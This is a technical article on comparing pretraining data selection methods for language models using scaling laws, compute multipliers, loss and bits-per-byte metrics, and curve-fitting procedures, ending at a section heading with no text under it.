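# Comparing pretraining data selection methods across compute scales with scaling laws and compute multipliers

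## Data selection, scaling laws and the argument that joins them

Pretraining data selection means choosing the text that a language model learns from out of a much larger collection. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It learns to do this in pretraining, a long first stage of training on billions or trillions of words, most of them copied from the public web. The web offers more text than most training runs can use, and much of it is spam, menus, error messages and copies of other pages. A data selection method is a rule for deciding which documents to keep.

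Researchers compare data selection rules by training a model on the dataset each rule produces and testing the models. Large models usually cost too much to train for this, so researchers use small ones, but a rule that wins with small models may lose with large ones. One solution is to train dozens of models of different sizes on each dataset and fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the results. The gap between two curves can then be stated as a compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute the worse dataset needs to reach the same result. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Apple, 2025) used over 500 models to estimate a multiplier of 2.1 for its own method over DCLM-Baseline, a strong public dataset. The method selects documents that resemble examples from benchmarks, the standard tests for language models.

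### From web crawl to training set

DCLM-Baseline is itself a good example of how a training set comes about. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, set up a shared test bed, DCLM, in which every participant starts from the same text and trains with the same code, so that only the data differ. The starting text is the data pool: everything that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, gathered from 2013 to 2022. It comes to 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens. (A token is the unit in which a model handles text, a common word or a fragment of a rarer one.)

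Five steps lead from the crawl to the training set.

The first step is to extract text from the HTML that a crawler saves. Common Crawl supplies its own plain-text version, but it keeps navigation bars and copyright notices, and its documents are about twice as long as those from stricter extraction programs. Li and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on Common Crawl's text and on text extracted by two other programs, trafilatura and resiliparse. They scored the models on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. The model trained on Common Crawl's text scored 20.7, compared with 24.5 for trafilatura and 24.1 for resiliparse. They chose resiliparse because it runs eight times faster than trafilatura.

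The next step is heuristic cleaning, which filters pages with hand-written rules. DCLM takes its rules from RefinedWeb, an earlier web dataset. One rule keeps only English pages, another drops pages with too much repetition, and a third requires at least two occurrences of very common words such as "the" and "of". Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran these rules on a random sample of the DCLM pool in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. The English rule alone left 28.2 percent of the tokens, and the whole set left 13 percent.

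Deduplication then removes copies. In *CuraWeb* (2026), a more recent dataset that follows the DCLM and FineWeb preprocessing, removing exact duplicates alone cut the number of documents from 184.9 billion to 41.4 billion. Li and colleagues also targeted near-copies. Their program keeps a compact record of the text it has already processed (a Bloom filter) and drops passages that repeat it.

The remaining text is readable and mostly unique, but there is still ten times as much of it as Li and colleagues wanted. So they scored it for quality with fastText, a small and very fast text classifier that uses only words and pairs of neighbouring words. They trained it on 400,000 documents. Half were positive examples, made up of instructions with answers from the OpenHermes 2.5 collection and questions with their top-rated answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The other half were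 random pages from an earlier RefinedWeb-style cleaning of the web. A page's score is the probability that the classifier assigns to the positive class, so "quality" here means resemblance to a clear answer to somebody's question. The choice of positive examples mattered a good deal, since models of about 7 billion parameters reached a task score of 41.0 with these examples and 35.7 with Wikipedia articles instead.

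In the last step, Li and colleagues set the threshold at the top 10 percent of documents, after finding that keeping 15 or 20 percent did worse (39.8 and 38.7). The resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, holds 3.8 trillion tokens, about 1.6 percent of the original pool.

Other pipelines have a similar outline and differ mostly in detail. A comparison in *CORTEX* (2026) lists deduplication for every web dataset it covers, including FineWeb, C4 and Nemotron-CC. Research on selection mostly varies the last two steps, scoring and threshold, so the word "unfiltered" can mislead. Mohri and colleagues use it for the raw 240-trillion-token pool, while the Apple study uses it for 24 trillion tokens that had already been processed with the RefinedWeb rules.

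### Counting compute

Three quantities describe the size of a training run. The parameters, N, are the adjustable numbers inside the network. The training tokens, D, are the tokens it processes, counted again each time they recur. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOPs) that the training takes, and a simple rule gives it from the other two:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

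The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs. DCLM has a standard run of almost exactly this size, which takes about 3,700 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s.

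The rule ignores some operations, such as those that relate distant tokens to one another. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) compared it with a fuller count and found that the two differed by 1 percent for a model with 6.8 billion parameters and 10 percent for one with 305 million. This error is the same for two datasets tested on identical models, so it has little effect on a comparison between them.

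### The Chinchilla formula

The same work by Hoffmann and colleagues is the source of the scaling law that most dataset comparisons build on. It predicts the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text: the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5 percent for the right token. After training over 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues described their losses with

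L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the level that the loss approaches with unlimited parameters and data. It is above zero because text is not fully predictable. The term A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite amount of data. Their sum is the reducible loss. The coefficients A and B set the scale of these penalties, and the exponents α and β determine how fast they fall as N and D grow.

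Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. These are still quoted, but they are slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made matters worse. Their own fit is

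L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For the run with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, this gives 1.817 + 0.182 + 0.175 = 2.17.

The same compute could have gone into a different run. A model of 35 billion parameters would have had to make do with 28 billion tokens, for a predicted loss of 2.24. One of 1.4 billion parameters could have had 700 billion tokens, for 2.23. Both splits are wasteful, since a well-balanced run reaches 2.23 with less than half the compute. The compute-optimal split is the one with the lowest loss for a given C, and a little calculus finds it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) has the steps: replace D by C/(6N), differentiate with respect to N, and set the result to zero. The condition that comes out is

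αA/N^α = βB/D^β

This means that one percent more parameters must give the same improvement as one percent more tokens. Because α and β are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget, and is about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the idea at large scale with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher had used the same compute, with four times the parameters and far fewer tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and Gopher scored 60.0 percent.

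*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 is optimal only in the sense that it minimises training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers who expect many users often overtrain a smaller model, giving it many more tokens than this ratio prescribes, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

If every run uses the compute-optimal split, the loss given by the formula depends only on compute, C. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the reducible loss as proportional to C raised to the power −αβ/(α + β). With the corrected constants, that exponent is about −0.18, so ten times the compute removes roughly a third of the reducible loss.

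### What a single scale cannot show

All five constants can depend on the training data, so researchers who compare two datasets fit the formula once for each dataset and compare the curves. A single-scale comparison, with one model size and one number of tokens, gives only one point on each curve, and very different curves can pass through the same point.

For example, suppose a baseline dataset has an irreducible loss of 1.80 and a reducible loss that is 0.70 at 10²⁰ FLOPs and falls as a power of compute with exponent 0.18. Three filtered datasets, X, Y and Z, have the same irreducible loss as the baseline, and each has a reducible loss of 0.65 at 10²⁰ FLOPs. They differ from one another only in their exponents.

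| Dataset | Exponent | Loss at 10²⁰ FLOPs | Loss at 10²² FLOPs | Loss at 10²⁴ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.18 | 2.450 + 0.050 = 2.500 | 2.106 | 1.933 |
| X | 0.18 | 2.450 | 2.084 | 1.924 |
| Y | 0.20 | 2.450 | 2.059 | 1.903 |
| Z | 0.16 | 2.450 | 2.111 | 1.949 |

At 10²⁰ FLOPs, filters X, Y and Z each reach a loss 0.05 lower than the baseline's. Z's lead disappears near 4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, the crossover beyond which it does worse than the baseline, so it is already behind at 10²² FLOPs. X's lead in loss shrinks from 0.050 to 0.009, but its compute advantage stays constant, since the baseline needs 1.5 times as much compute to match it at every scale. Y's lead in loss also shrinks, but its compute advantage grows from 1.5 times to about 4.2 times.

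Crossovers also happen in real experiments. Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, compared CLIP and MaMMUT, two ways of training models on images with captions. CLIP did better at small compute budgets and MaMMUT at large ones, with the crossover between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOPs on all three datasets they tried. Mohri and colleagues saw crossovers between datasets too, and in their small-scale experiments the raw, unfiltered pool went from the worst dataset to the best as compute grew.

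### Six premises

Inferring from a set of small training runs that a filter is worth twice the compute requires six assumptions.

1. The score means the same for every dataset. Hoffmann and colleagues could use the loss on the training text, since they varied the model and kept the data fixed. Across datasets this fails, because a model trained on monotonous text can reach a low loss on that text and predict everything else badly. A common test text is better, but the choice of text matters too: in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), a change of test text could reverse which of two training sets seemed to improve faster.

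2. The fitted curve describes the runs. The Chinchilla formula fits its own original data well, but in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) its predictions got worse the further the predicted runs lay beyond the fitted ones in compute. Careless experiments can also hide the curve. Lourie and colleagues, working with models of 4 to 34 million parameters, found no visible law when they tried 4 combinations of training settings per scale, and an accurate one when they tried 256.

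3. The gap between the curves can be stated as one ratio. This holds for X in the table. For Y and Z, a multiplier has no meaning until somebody names the scale or the loss at which it applies.

4. The advantage persists at larger scale. The Apple study stops at 10²² FLOPs, and Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest pretraining runs, which is 50,000 times more. There is some comfort in the record of small experiments. Datasets in DCLM ranked much the same with small models as with larger ones, and in *DataDecide* (2025) a ranking at one small scale picked the better dataset as efficiently as eight ways of extrapolating scaling laws. Trends in the same experiments seemed to cross often, however, and the researchers had difficulty telling real crossovers from noise.

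5. Selected data does not run out. Classical scaling laws take for granted that fresh tokens are always available, as *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) points out. A strict filter makes this doubtful. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters calls for 20 trillion tokens, and DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion, so the model would go through the whole set more than five times. Repetition of this kind (each pass is an epoch) is also behind the reversal that Mohri and colleagues observed.

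6. The costs left out are small. C covers the training of the model and nothing before or after it. A filter that keeps one document in ten must still score all ten. With fastText this is cheap. Li and colleagues also tried a language model of 7 billion parameters as the judge of quality; it did worse than fastText, and given the expense they did not take it to a larger scale.

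## Which score makes models trained on different data comparable

To compare two datasets, researchers need a score that means the same thing for both. Training loss does not meet this requirement, because it is low for any dataset whose text is easy to predict.

The loss of a model on any text is the sum of two parts:

loss = entropy of the text + mismatch between the model and the text

The entropy measures how unpredictable the text is even for a perfect predictor. The mismatch, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss caused by the model's probabilities differing from the true ones. Only the mismatch depends on the model, but training loss includes both, and the entropy changes with the dataset.

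Filtering can greatly lower a model's loss on held-out text from its own training set, because the filtered text is easier to predict. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* fits scaling laws to this loss and reports an irreducible loss of 1.69 for the unfiltered version of Nemotron-CC, a web dataset, and 1.29 for a version that keeps only the top 3 percent of tokens. The difference of 0.40 is larger than the entire reducible loss (0.36) that the Chinchilla formula gives for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens.

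### Loss on a common text

If all the models are tested on the same text, the entropy is the same for each, so their scores differ only in the mismatch, which depends on how closely the training data resemble the test text.

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) trained three 417-million-parameter models, each on about 8 billion tokens from a different dataset. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages chosen for their educational value, C4 is a cleaned web crawl, and The Pile mixes web pages with papers, code and other sources. The table gives each model's loss on four texts, its average loss over those four and C4, and its average loss on the correct answers to five benchmarks.

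| Training data | The Pile | FineWeb-Edu | RefinedWeb | SlimPajama | Average with C4 | Benchmark answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.89 | 2.90 | 3.74 | 3.72 | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | 2.75 | 3.32 | 3.77 | 3.49 | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 | 4.05 | 3.29 | 3.82 | 3.57 | 3.58 | 4.78 |

Models do best on the kind of text they were trained on. But even on RefinedWeb and SlimPajama, which none of the three models trained on, the rankings conflict. FineWeb-Edu is the best training set when models are evaluated on RefinedWeb and the worst when they are evaluated on SlimPajama. Averaging over several texts doesn't resolve the conflict, because the Pile has the best average while FineWeb-Edu is far ahead on benchmark answers.

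In the last column, FineWeb-Edu leads C4 by 0.74, but about five sixths of that lead comes from MMLU, where its loss is 2.24 and C4's is 5.33. A gap that large may have as much to do with the exam's format as with the models' knowledge. The C4 model has the lower loss on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short scene, and on PIQA, which is about everyday physical tasks.

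*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* shows the same problem in curves of benchmark performance against loss on a test text. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama (another large web-based collection) followed the same curve when the test text was C4, but C4 looked much better when the test text was code in 100 programming languages. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, RedPajama looked better when the test text was C4 and worse when it was code.

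A larger study suggests that such disagreements are common among filters. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) built 23 variants of a web crawl and fitted scaling laws to each on 21 test texts, ranging from e-mails and film subtitles to patents. They then ranked the variants by each fitted constant and measured how well the rankings agreed across test texts using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

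| Variants ranked | A | B | α | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 filtered by rules | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 9 with text rewritten by a language model | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

For the rule-based filters, the agreement is only moderate. However, the table ranks them by fitted constants rather than by loss, and the constants are hard to estimate separately. Among the filtered variants, the correlation was 0.88 between A and α and 0.96 between B and β. A fit can raise a coefficient and its exponent together and leave the predicted loss almost unchanged, so rankings by loss could agree better than the table suggests. These figures are a good reason not to judge a filter by a single constant, such as its exponent, on a single test text.

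### Bits per byte on benchmark answers

One way to choose the test text is to start from the abilities that matter and use the correct answers to questions about them. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, did this for eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Their score, bits per byte, is

bits per byte = −log₂ P(correct answer | question) / length of the answer in bytes

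where P is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. In plain English text a byte is one character, with spaces and punctuation included.

One HellaSwag question describes a woman trying to bathe a dog that keeps running away. The right continuation is "gets the dog wet, then it runs away again.", which has 42 characters, or 42 bytes. A model that gives it a probability of 2⁻⁴², about one in 4.4 trillion, scores 1 bit per byte. A better model might give it a probability of 2⁻²¹, about one in 2 million, and score 0.5 bits per byte.

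Dividing a model's total loss on a text by the number of bytes, instead of the number of tokens, makes models with different tokenizers comparable. If one tokenizer splits a 42-byte sentence into 10 tokens and another splits it into 14, two models that give the sentence the same probability of 2⁻⁴² have losses of 2.91 and 2.08 nats per token, but both have a loss of 1 bit per byte.

Bits per byte can also show progress that accuracy doesn't. A small model may score no better than chance on a hard exam while the probability it gives the right answers is already rising. In work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, one model never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, but its loss on the correct answers followed a smooth curve.

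The score ignores the wrong answers, which is a weakness. A model that has learned how HellaSwag continuations usually sound will give more probability to all four options, so its bits per byte improve even if it is no better at choosing among them. Bhagia and colleagues also tried a loss that takes the wrong answers into account, but it predicted accuracy less well on their most reliable benchmarks. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the relative error of the predicted MMLU accuracy was 18.3 percent with this loss and 1.3 percent with bits per byte.

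### Turning bits per byte into accuracy

Most readers want to know how many questions a model gets right, so researchers usually convert bits per byte into accuracy. When Bhagia and colleagues instead predicted accuracy directly from model size and training tokens, their predictions were off by more than 30 percentage points on average. Accuracy stays near the level of guessing for small models, then climbs, then flattens as it approaches 100 percent, and the Chinchilla formula can't produce a curve of that shape.

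They therefore used two steps. The first fits the Chinchilla formula to the bits per byte of each benchmark. The second maps bits per byte, L, to accuracy with an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

accuracy = c₁ / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + c₂

The Apple study uses the same two steps. The table gives its MMLU constants for unfiltered Nemotron-CC and for the 10% of tokens that the study's own method ranks highest.

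| Constant | Meaning | Unfiltered | Top 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₂ | accuracy at very high loss, close to guessing (0.25) | 0.231 | 0.241 |
| c₁ | height of the full rise above c₂ | 0.901 | 0.815 |
| k | steepness, negative because accuracy falls as loss rises | −4.21 | −5.14 |
| L₀ | loss at which the curve is halfway up | 0.420 | 0.509 |

Both curves give an accuracy of almost exactly 1 at a loss of zero, because both studies add an artificial data point with a loss of 0 and an accuracy of 100 percent. The sum of c₁ and c₂ is above 1, but the curves never reach it because loss cannot go below zero.

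As an example, take a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion unfiltered tokens. The first step gives

L = 0.594 + 154/N^0.316 + 276/D^0.303 = 0.594 + 0.119 + 0.116 = 0.83

The unfiltered sigmoid turns 0.83 bits per byte into an accuracy of 36.7 percent. The filtered one turns the same 0.83 into 37.2 percent.

Half a point sounds negligible, but it matters once somebody converts it into compute. At this size, doubling the compute improves the predicted accuracy on unfiltered data by about 1.2 points, so half a point is worth about a third more compute. A researcher who used one sigmoid for both datasets could introduce an error of that size into the comparison. The Apple study fits a separate sigmoid for every benchmark and every dataset, because it found significant differences between data pools, selection methods and retention rates. (On MMLU the difference is hard to separate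 from noise: the two fitted curves miss their own data by 0.2 to 0.3 points on average.)

Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used them to predict the benchmark scores of two large models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. Training all 16 small models took less than 1 percent of the large models' compute. The predictions were within 2 points on four of the eight benchmarks, and the average error over all eight was about 4 points.

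That error is small enough for planning a training run but often too large for choosing between two good datasets. The Apple study's method beat DCLM-Baseline by 1.7 points on average in its largest runs, which is less than half the error. Some of the error probably affects both datasets alike and cancels when one prediction is subtracted from the other, but this isn't guaranteed. It is safer to compare datasets within the range of compute that the experiments cover.

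### Rewriting MMLU

The sigmoid works only for a benchmark on which accuracy changes smoothly with loss, and on MMLU in its usual form it does not. In this format, a model sees a question with four options labelled A to D and must reply with a letter. Small models cannot do this even when they have learned something about the subject. According to Bhagia and colleagues, the skill appears only in models with several billion parameters.

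This can distort a comparison of datasets. In the Apple study, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion unfiltered tokens from the DCLM pool scored 27.4 percent, barely above chance, while the same model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 52.8. With ten times as many tokens, the scores were 54.6 and 63.1. The filtered data's lead fell from 25 points to 8.5, mostly because the model trained on unfiltered data no longer scored near chance. Testing only at the smaller scale would have greatly exaggerated the filter's value.

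The Apple study therefore uses a rewritten version, MMLU-Direct, for its scaling laws. The model is given only the question, and the researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to the text of each option. Accuracy plotted against bits per byte follows a smooth curve in this format but an irregular one in the original. Scores in the two formats rise together, so the rewritten version still separates strong models from weak ones.

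The drawback is that MMLU-Direct gives lower scores than the original exam for models trained with more than about 10²¹ FLOPs. In the example above, the fitted curves predict 36.7 percent for the model trained on unfiltered Nemotron-CC, while a model of that size trained on the same data scored 50.7 percent on the original exam. Accuracies read off these curves are therefore not comparable to the MMLU scores that developers publish.

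### Equal loss does not mean equal ability

Two models with the same loss on a common text may not be equally capable if they were trained on different data.

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, proposed a formula for how a model's loss on one text relates to its loss on another:

L_y ≈ K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the losses on the two texts. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that a model trained on the given dataset could reach on them, and K and κ are fitted constants. The reducible loss on one text is a power law in the reducible loss on the other.

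Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested what changes this relation, using more than 6,000 model checkpoints. They varied one factor at a time and checked whether the models moved to a new curve. Model size, context length and the usual training settings made almost no difference. Changing the tokenizer or replacing a Transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, made little difference. Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially. Even The Pile and its deduplicated version gave slightly different curves.

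This means that equal loss is good evidence of equal ability when the data are the same, and poor evidence when they differ. A Llama and a Mamba model that both trained on C4 had losses of 4.78 and 4.75 on the benchmark answers. The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on C4 have the same average loss on the five texts in the table, 3.58, but 4.04 and 4.78 on the answers. (The match between architectures is not perfect either: on FineWeb-Edu the Llama model had 4.04 and the Mamba model 3.88.)

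Loss on a common text is therefore a sound basis for comparing architectures but a weak one for comparing data filters. This also explains an odd result in the work of Bhagia and colleagues. When they predicted the ARC-Challenge accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model, the relative error was 1.4 percent using loss on C4 and 16.9 percent using bits per byte on the benchmark's own answers. All their models had trained on the same mixture of data, and general loss is reliable under that condition.

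A lab that has a scaling law for one dataset can also use this relation to derive a law for a second dataset after training only a few models on it. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* does this with eight runs on ProofPile 2, a mathematical collection, and reports that the method can do better than fitting a new law from scratch. Comparisons then take less compute, but someone still has to choose the text on which to compare the models.

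### How many benchmarks scale smoothly

All of this assumes that benchmark performance follows a regular curve. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) found encouraging evidence for this in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models on three datasets and related the average error over a group of benchmarks to perplexity, the exponential of the loss. With this relation they predicted the average error of two larger models from experiments that took a twentieth of the compute.

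*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* re-examined the same experiments on 46 benchmarks individually. Performance improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18 of them (39 percent). On the other 28, it got worse, went up and down, showed no trend, was too noisy to interpret, or stayed flat and then jumped.

The two results are compatible, since an average can be smooth when many of its parts are not. The 39 percent is how often performance followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss on general text, not how often the two-step method works. A benchmark that stays flat and then jumps fails the straight-line test, but a sigmoid can describe it.

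Some of the irregularity also comes from how researchers run a benchmark. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy went up and down in Gadre and colleagues' experiments but rose steadily in those of *DataDecide*, which differed in details such as the number of answer options. BoolQ, a yes-or-no benchmark, showed no trend in *DataDecide* because the paper's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

Researchers who use the two-step method also choose which benchmarks to use. Bhagia and colleagues left out BoolQ and WinoGrande because both were too noisy. The more a benchmark's loss fluctuated near the end of a small model's training, the larger the error in the large model's predicted accuracy tended to be, with a correlation of 0.82.

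The Apple study kept WinoGrande, and its fitted constants show why the benchmark is difficult. On unfiltered Nemotron-CC, k is about −58 for WinoGrande and −4 for MMLU. Near the scores of 7-billion-parameter models, an error of 0.01 bits per byte in the first step changes the predicted accuracy by about seven points on WinoGrande and half a point on MMLU. The study's average first-step error on WinoGrande is only 0.002 bits per byte, but even that changes the predicted accuracy by more than a point.

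Nicholas Lourie co-led the study behind the 39 percent. In later work, Lourie and colleagues compare network designs without predicting individual benchmarks. They rely instead on the finding that models trained on the same data have equal capabilities when their loss is equal. They say that research on data probably needs other techniques, which is reasonable because such research changes the data.

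### When two scores pick different winners

Whether a filter appears to help can depend on the score. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) studied classifier-based filters like the one behind DCLM-Baseline. They used several sets of high-quality documents as positive examples, including the mix used for DCLM-Baseline. For each set, they filtered the RedPajama-V2 pool at different retention rates and trained 350-million-parameter models without repeating data. They then measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and its loss on the high-quality set itself.

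Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy, but with OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, accuracy dipped at the strictest settings, probably because the selected pages were too specialised. Loss on the high-quality set, the documents that define quality, fell at first as the filter became stricter and then rose again. With two of the sets, OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters gave a higher loss than no filter. A researcher who chose by this loss would therefore use a mild filter or none, even though a strict one usually gives higher accuracy.

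The explanation lies in what the classifier computes. If it is as accurate as possible, and trained on equal numbers of high-quality and ordinary documents, the score of a document x is

s(x) = p_high(x) / (p_high(x) + p_pool(x))

where p_high and p_pool are the probabilities of the document in the high-quality set and in the pool. The ranking therefore depends on the ratio of the two. Suppose one document has a probability of 4 units in the high-quality set and 4 in the pool, and another has 1 and 0.1. The first is four times as typical of the high-quality set, but its score is 0.5 and the second document's is 0.91. A strict filter keeps the second and drops the first. It selects pages that are unlike the rest of the web, and these are not always the pages most like the high-quality set.

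Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by sorting the documents of KnowledgePile into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, loss on the top group fell steadily and loss on the bottom group rose sharply. Averaging the losses over all ten groups gives the fall and then rise seen for the whole set. The top groups were also closest to ARC-Easy in content, so the filter had in effect selected for the part of KnowledgePile that resembles ARC-Easy rather than for the whole set. This is how training on filtered web text could beat training on the high-quality set itself, even when that set was large enough.

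Accuracy was the right score if the goal is to answer science questions, and the high-quality set was a poor test text because it contained a good deal of ordinary material. But most of these experiments use only ARC-Easy, and higher accuracy on one exam is weak evidence that a model has improved in general. The filtered models also became worse at predicting the bottom groups of KnowledgePile, which were still part of a collection that people had considered worth having. Using more benchmarks reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the Apple study, the filter that ranked first on the ten benchmarks it targeted ranked only third on 39 others.

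## Fitting a scaling law to a grid of training runs

A dataset's scaling law has five constants, and researchers estimate them from dozens of training runs (the Apple study trained 53 models per dataset). The full procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a grid of model sizes N and token counts D.
2. Choose a batch size and a learning rate for each cell of the grid.
3. Train a model for each cell and measure its loss on the test text.
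4. Weight the runs so that no range of compute dominates the fit.
5. Find the values of E, A, B, α and β that best match the measured losses.
6. Repeat step 5 on random resamples of the runs to see how uncertain the result is.
7. Use the fitted formula to work out the best N and D for each compute budget.

*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in training, evaluation and curve fitting may lead to significantly different conclusions. It also found that many papers omit details needed to reproduce the fit.

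### Planning and training the runs

The grid has to vary N and D separately. If every model were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, N and D would always rise together, and the fit could not separate the effect of too few parameters from the effect of too little data.

A sparse grid also makes predictions worse. *Skaling* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to a full grid of runs and to an L-shaped selection from it. On runs far outside the grid, the L-shaped selection gave four times the error of the full grid, and on a second collection of runs it gave nearly three times the error. The increase is partly due to the formula. A variant that raises the sum of the two penalties to an extra fitted power had about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's error when fitted to the first L-shaped grid, but was only slightly better when fitted to the full one.

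The batch size is the amount of text a model processes before each update to its parameters, and the learning rate controls how large each update is. The best settings depend on the size of the model. Researchers often tune them on small models and use a formula to choose the settings for larger ones.

Lourie and colleagues measured how much several such choices matter. Tuning the settings separately for each combination of N and D halved the squared error of their predictions for a larger model. Lowering the learning rate gradually towards the end of training cut the error by 98 percent. How they counted parameters hardly mattered. Six definitions all gave a reasonable law, even though they differed, for example, in whether they included the table that turns tokens into numbers.

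Weights are useful because small runs take little compute and tend to outnumber large ones in the grid. If 40 of 50 runs use less than 10²⁰ FLOPs, they supply 80 percent of the terms in the fit, which may then describe the ten large runs badly. One correction is to divide the runs into ranges of compute and weight each run by 1 divided by the number of runs in its range. But this gives a few large runs much more influence, so if one has an unusual loss by chance, it distorts the fit more.

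### The objective

The fitting program searches for the constants that minimise a measure of the total error. Hoffmann and colleagues used this one, which is still the standard choice:

minimise over a, b, e, α, β: Σᵢ Huber( LSE(a − α log Nᵢ, b − β log Dᵢ, e) − log Lᵢ )

Here Lᵢ is the measured loss of run i, and LSE is the log-sum-exp function, LSE(x, y, z) = log(eˣ + eʸ + eᶻ). The symbols a, b and e are the logarithms of A, B and E. Since exp(a − α log N) equals A/N^α, the LSE term is the logarithm of the loss that the Chinchilla formula predicts. A weighted fit multiplies each run's term by its weight.

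Searching for a, b and e guarantees that A, B and E stay positive. It also keeps the numbers manageable, since A = 482 becomes a = 6.2 and B = 2,085 becomes b = 7.6.

Taking the logarithm of the loss makes the errors relative, so a prediction that is 1 percent off counts the same for a small model with a loss of 4 as for a large one with a loss of 2.

The Huber function protects against outliers. For an error z it is

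- z²/2 if |z| is at most δ
- δ(|z| − δ/2) if |z| is larger

with δ = 0.001. Small errors count by their square and large ones only in proportion to their size. Suppose one run is off by 0.1 percent and another, which went wrong in training, by 5 percent. With squared errors, the second run would count 2,500 times as much as the first. With the Huber function it counts 99 times as much.

The last protection is to start the search from many points. The standard optimiser, L-BFGS, moves from its starting point to a nearby local minimum, which may not be the global one. Hoffmann and colleagues ran it from a grid of 4,500 combinations of starting values and kept the best result.

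Papers disagree on whether to fit the logarithm of the loss or the loss itself. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, found no strong evidence in six real experiments that the scatter in the loss changes with compute. If the scatter is constant, minimizing squared errors on the loss itself is the better choice. But Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, mention that in their experience fitting the logarithm extrapolates better.

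### The bootstrap and the compute-optimal path

The best fit gives one value for each constant but doesn't show how uncertain that value is. Researchers estimate the uncertainty with the bootstrap. With 240 runs, they draw 240 times at random with replacement, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. They refit the formula to this sample and repeat the process, often thousands of times. The standard deviation of a constant across the refits is its standard error. The same resamples can also show the uncertainty of a prediction, which is usually more interesting than that of a constant. The Apple study uses them this way for its predicted accuracies.

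A bootstrap measures how much the result depends on which runs happened to be in the sample. It can't detect an error that all the runs share, such as a learning rate that suits one dataset better than another.

The last step is to find the compute-optimal path, which is the best N and D for each compute budget C. Under the fitted formula, the best N grows as C^(β/(α + β)). If α and β are equal, the exponent is 0.5, so quadrupling the compute doubles both the optimal number of parameters and the optimal number of tokens.

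### What went wrong in the original Chinchilla fit

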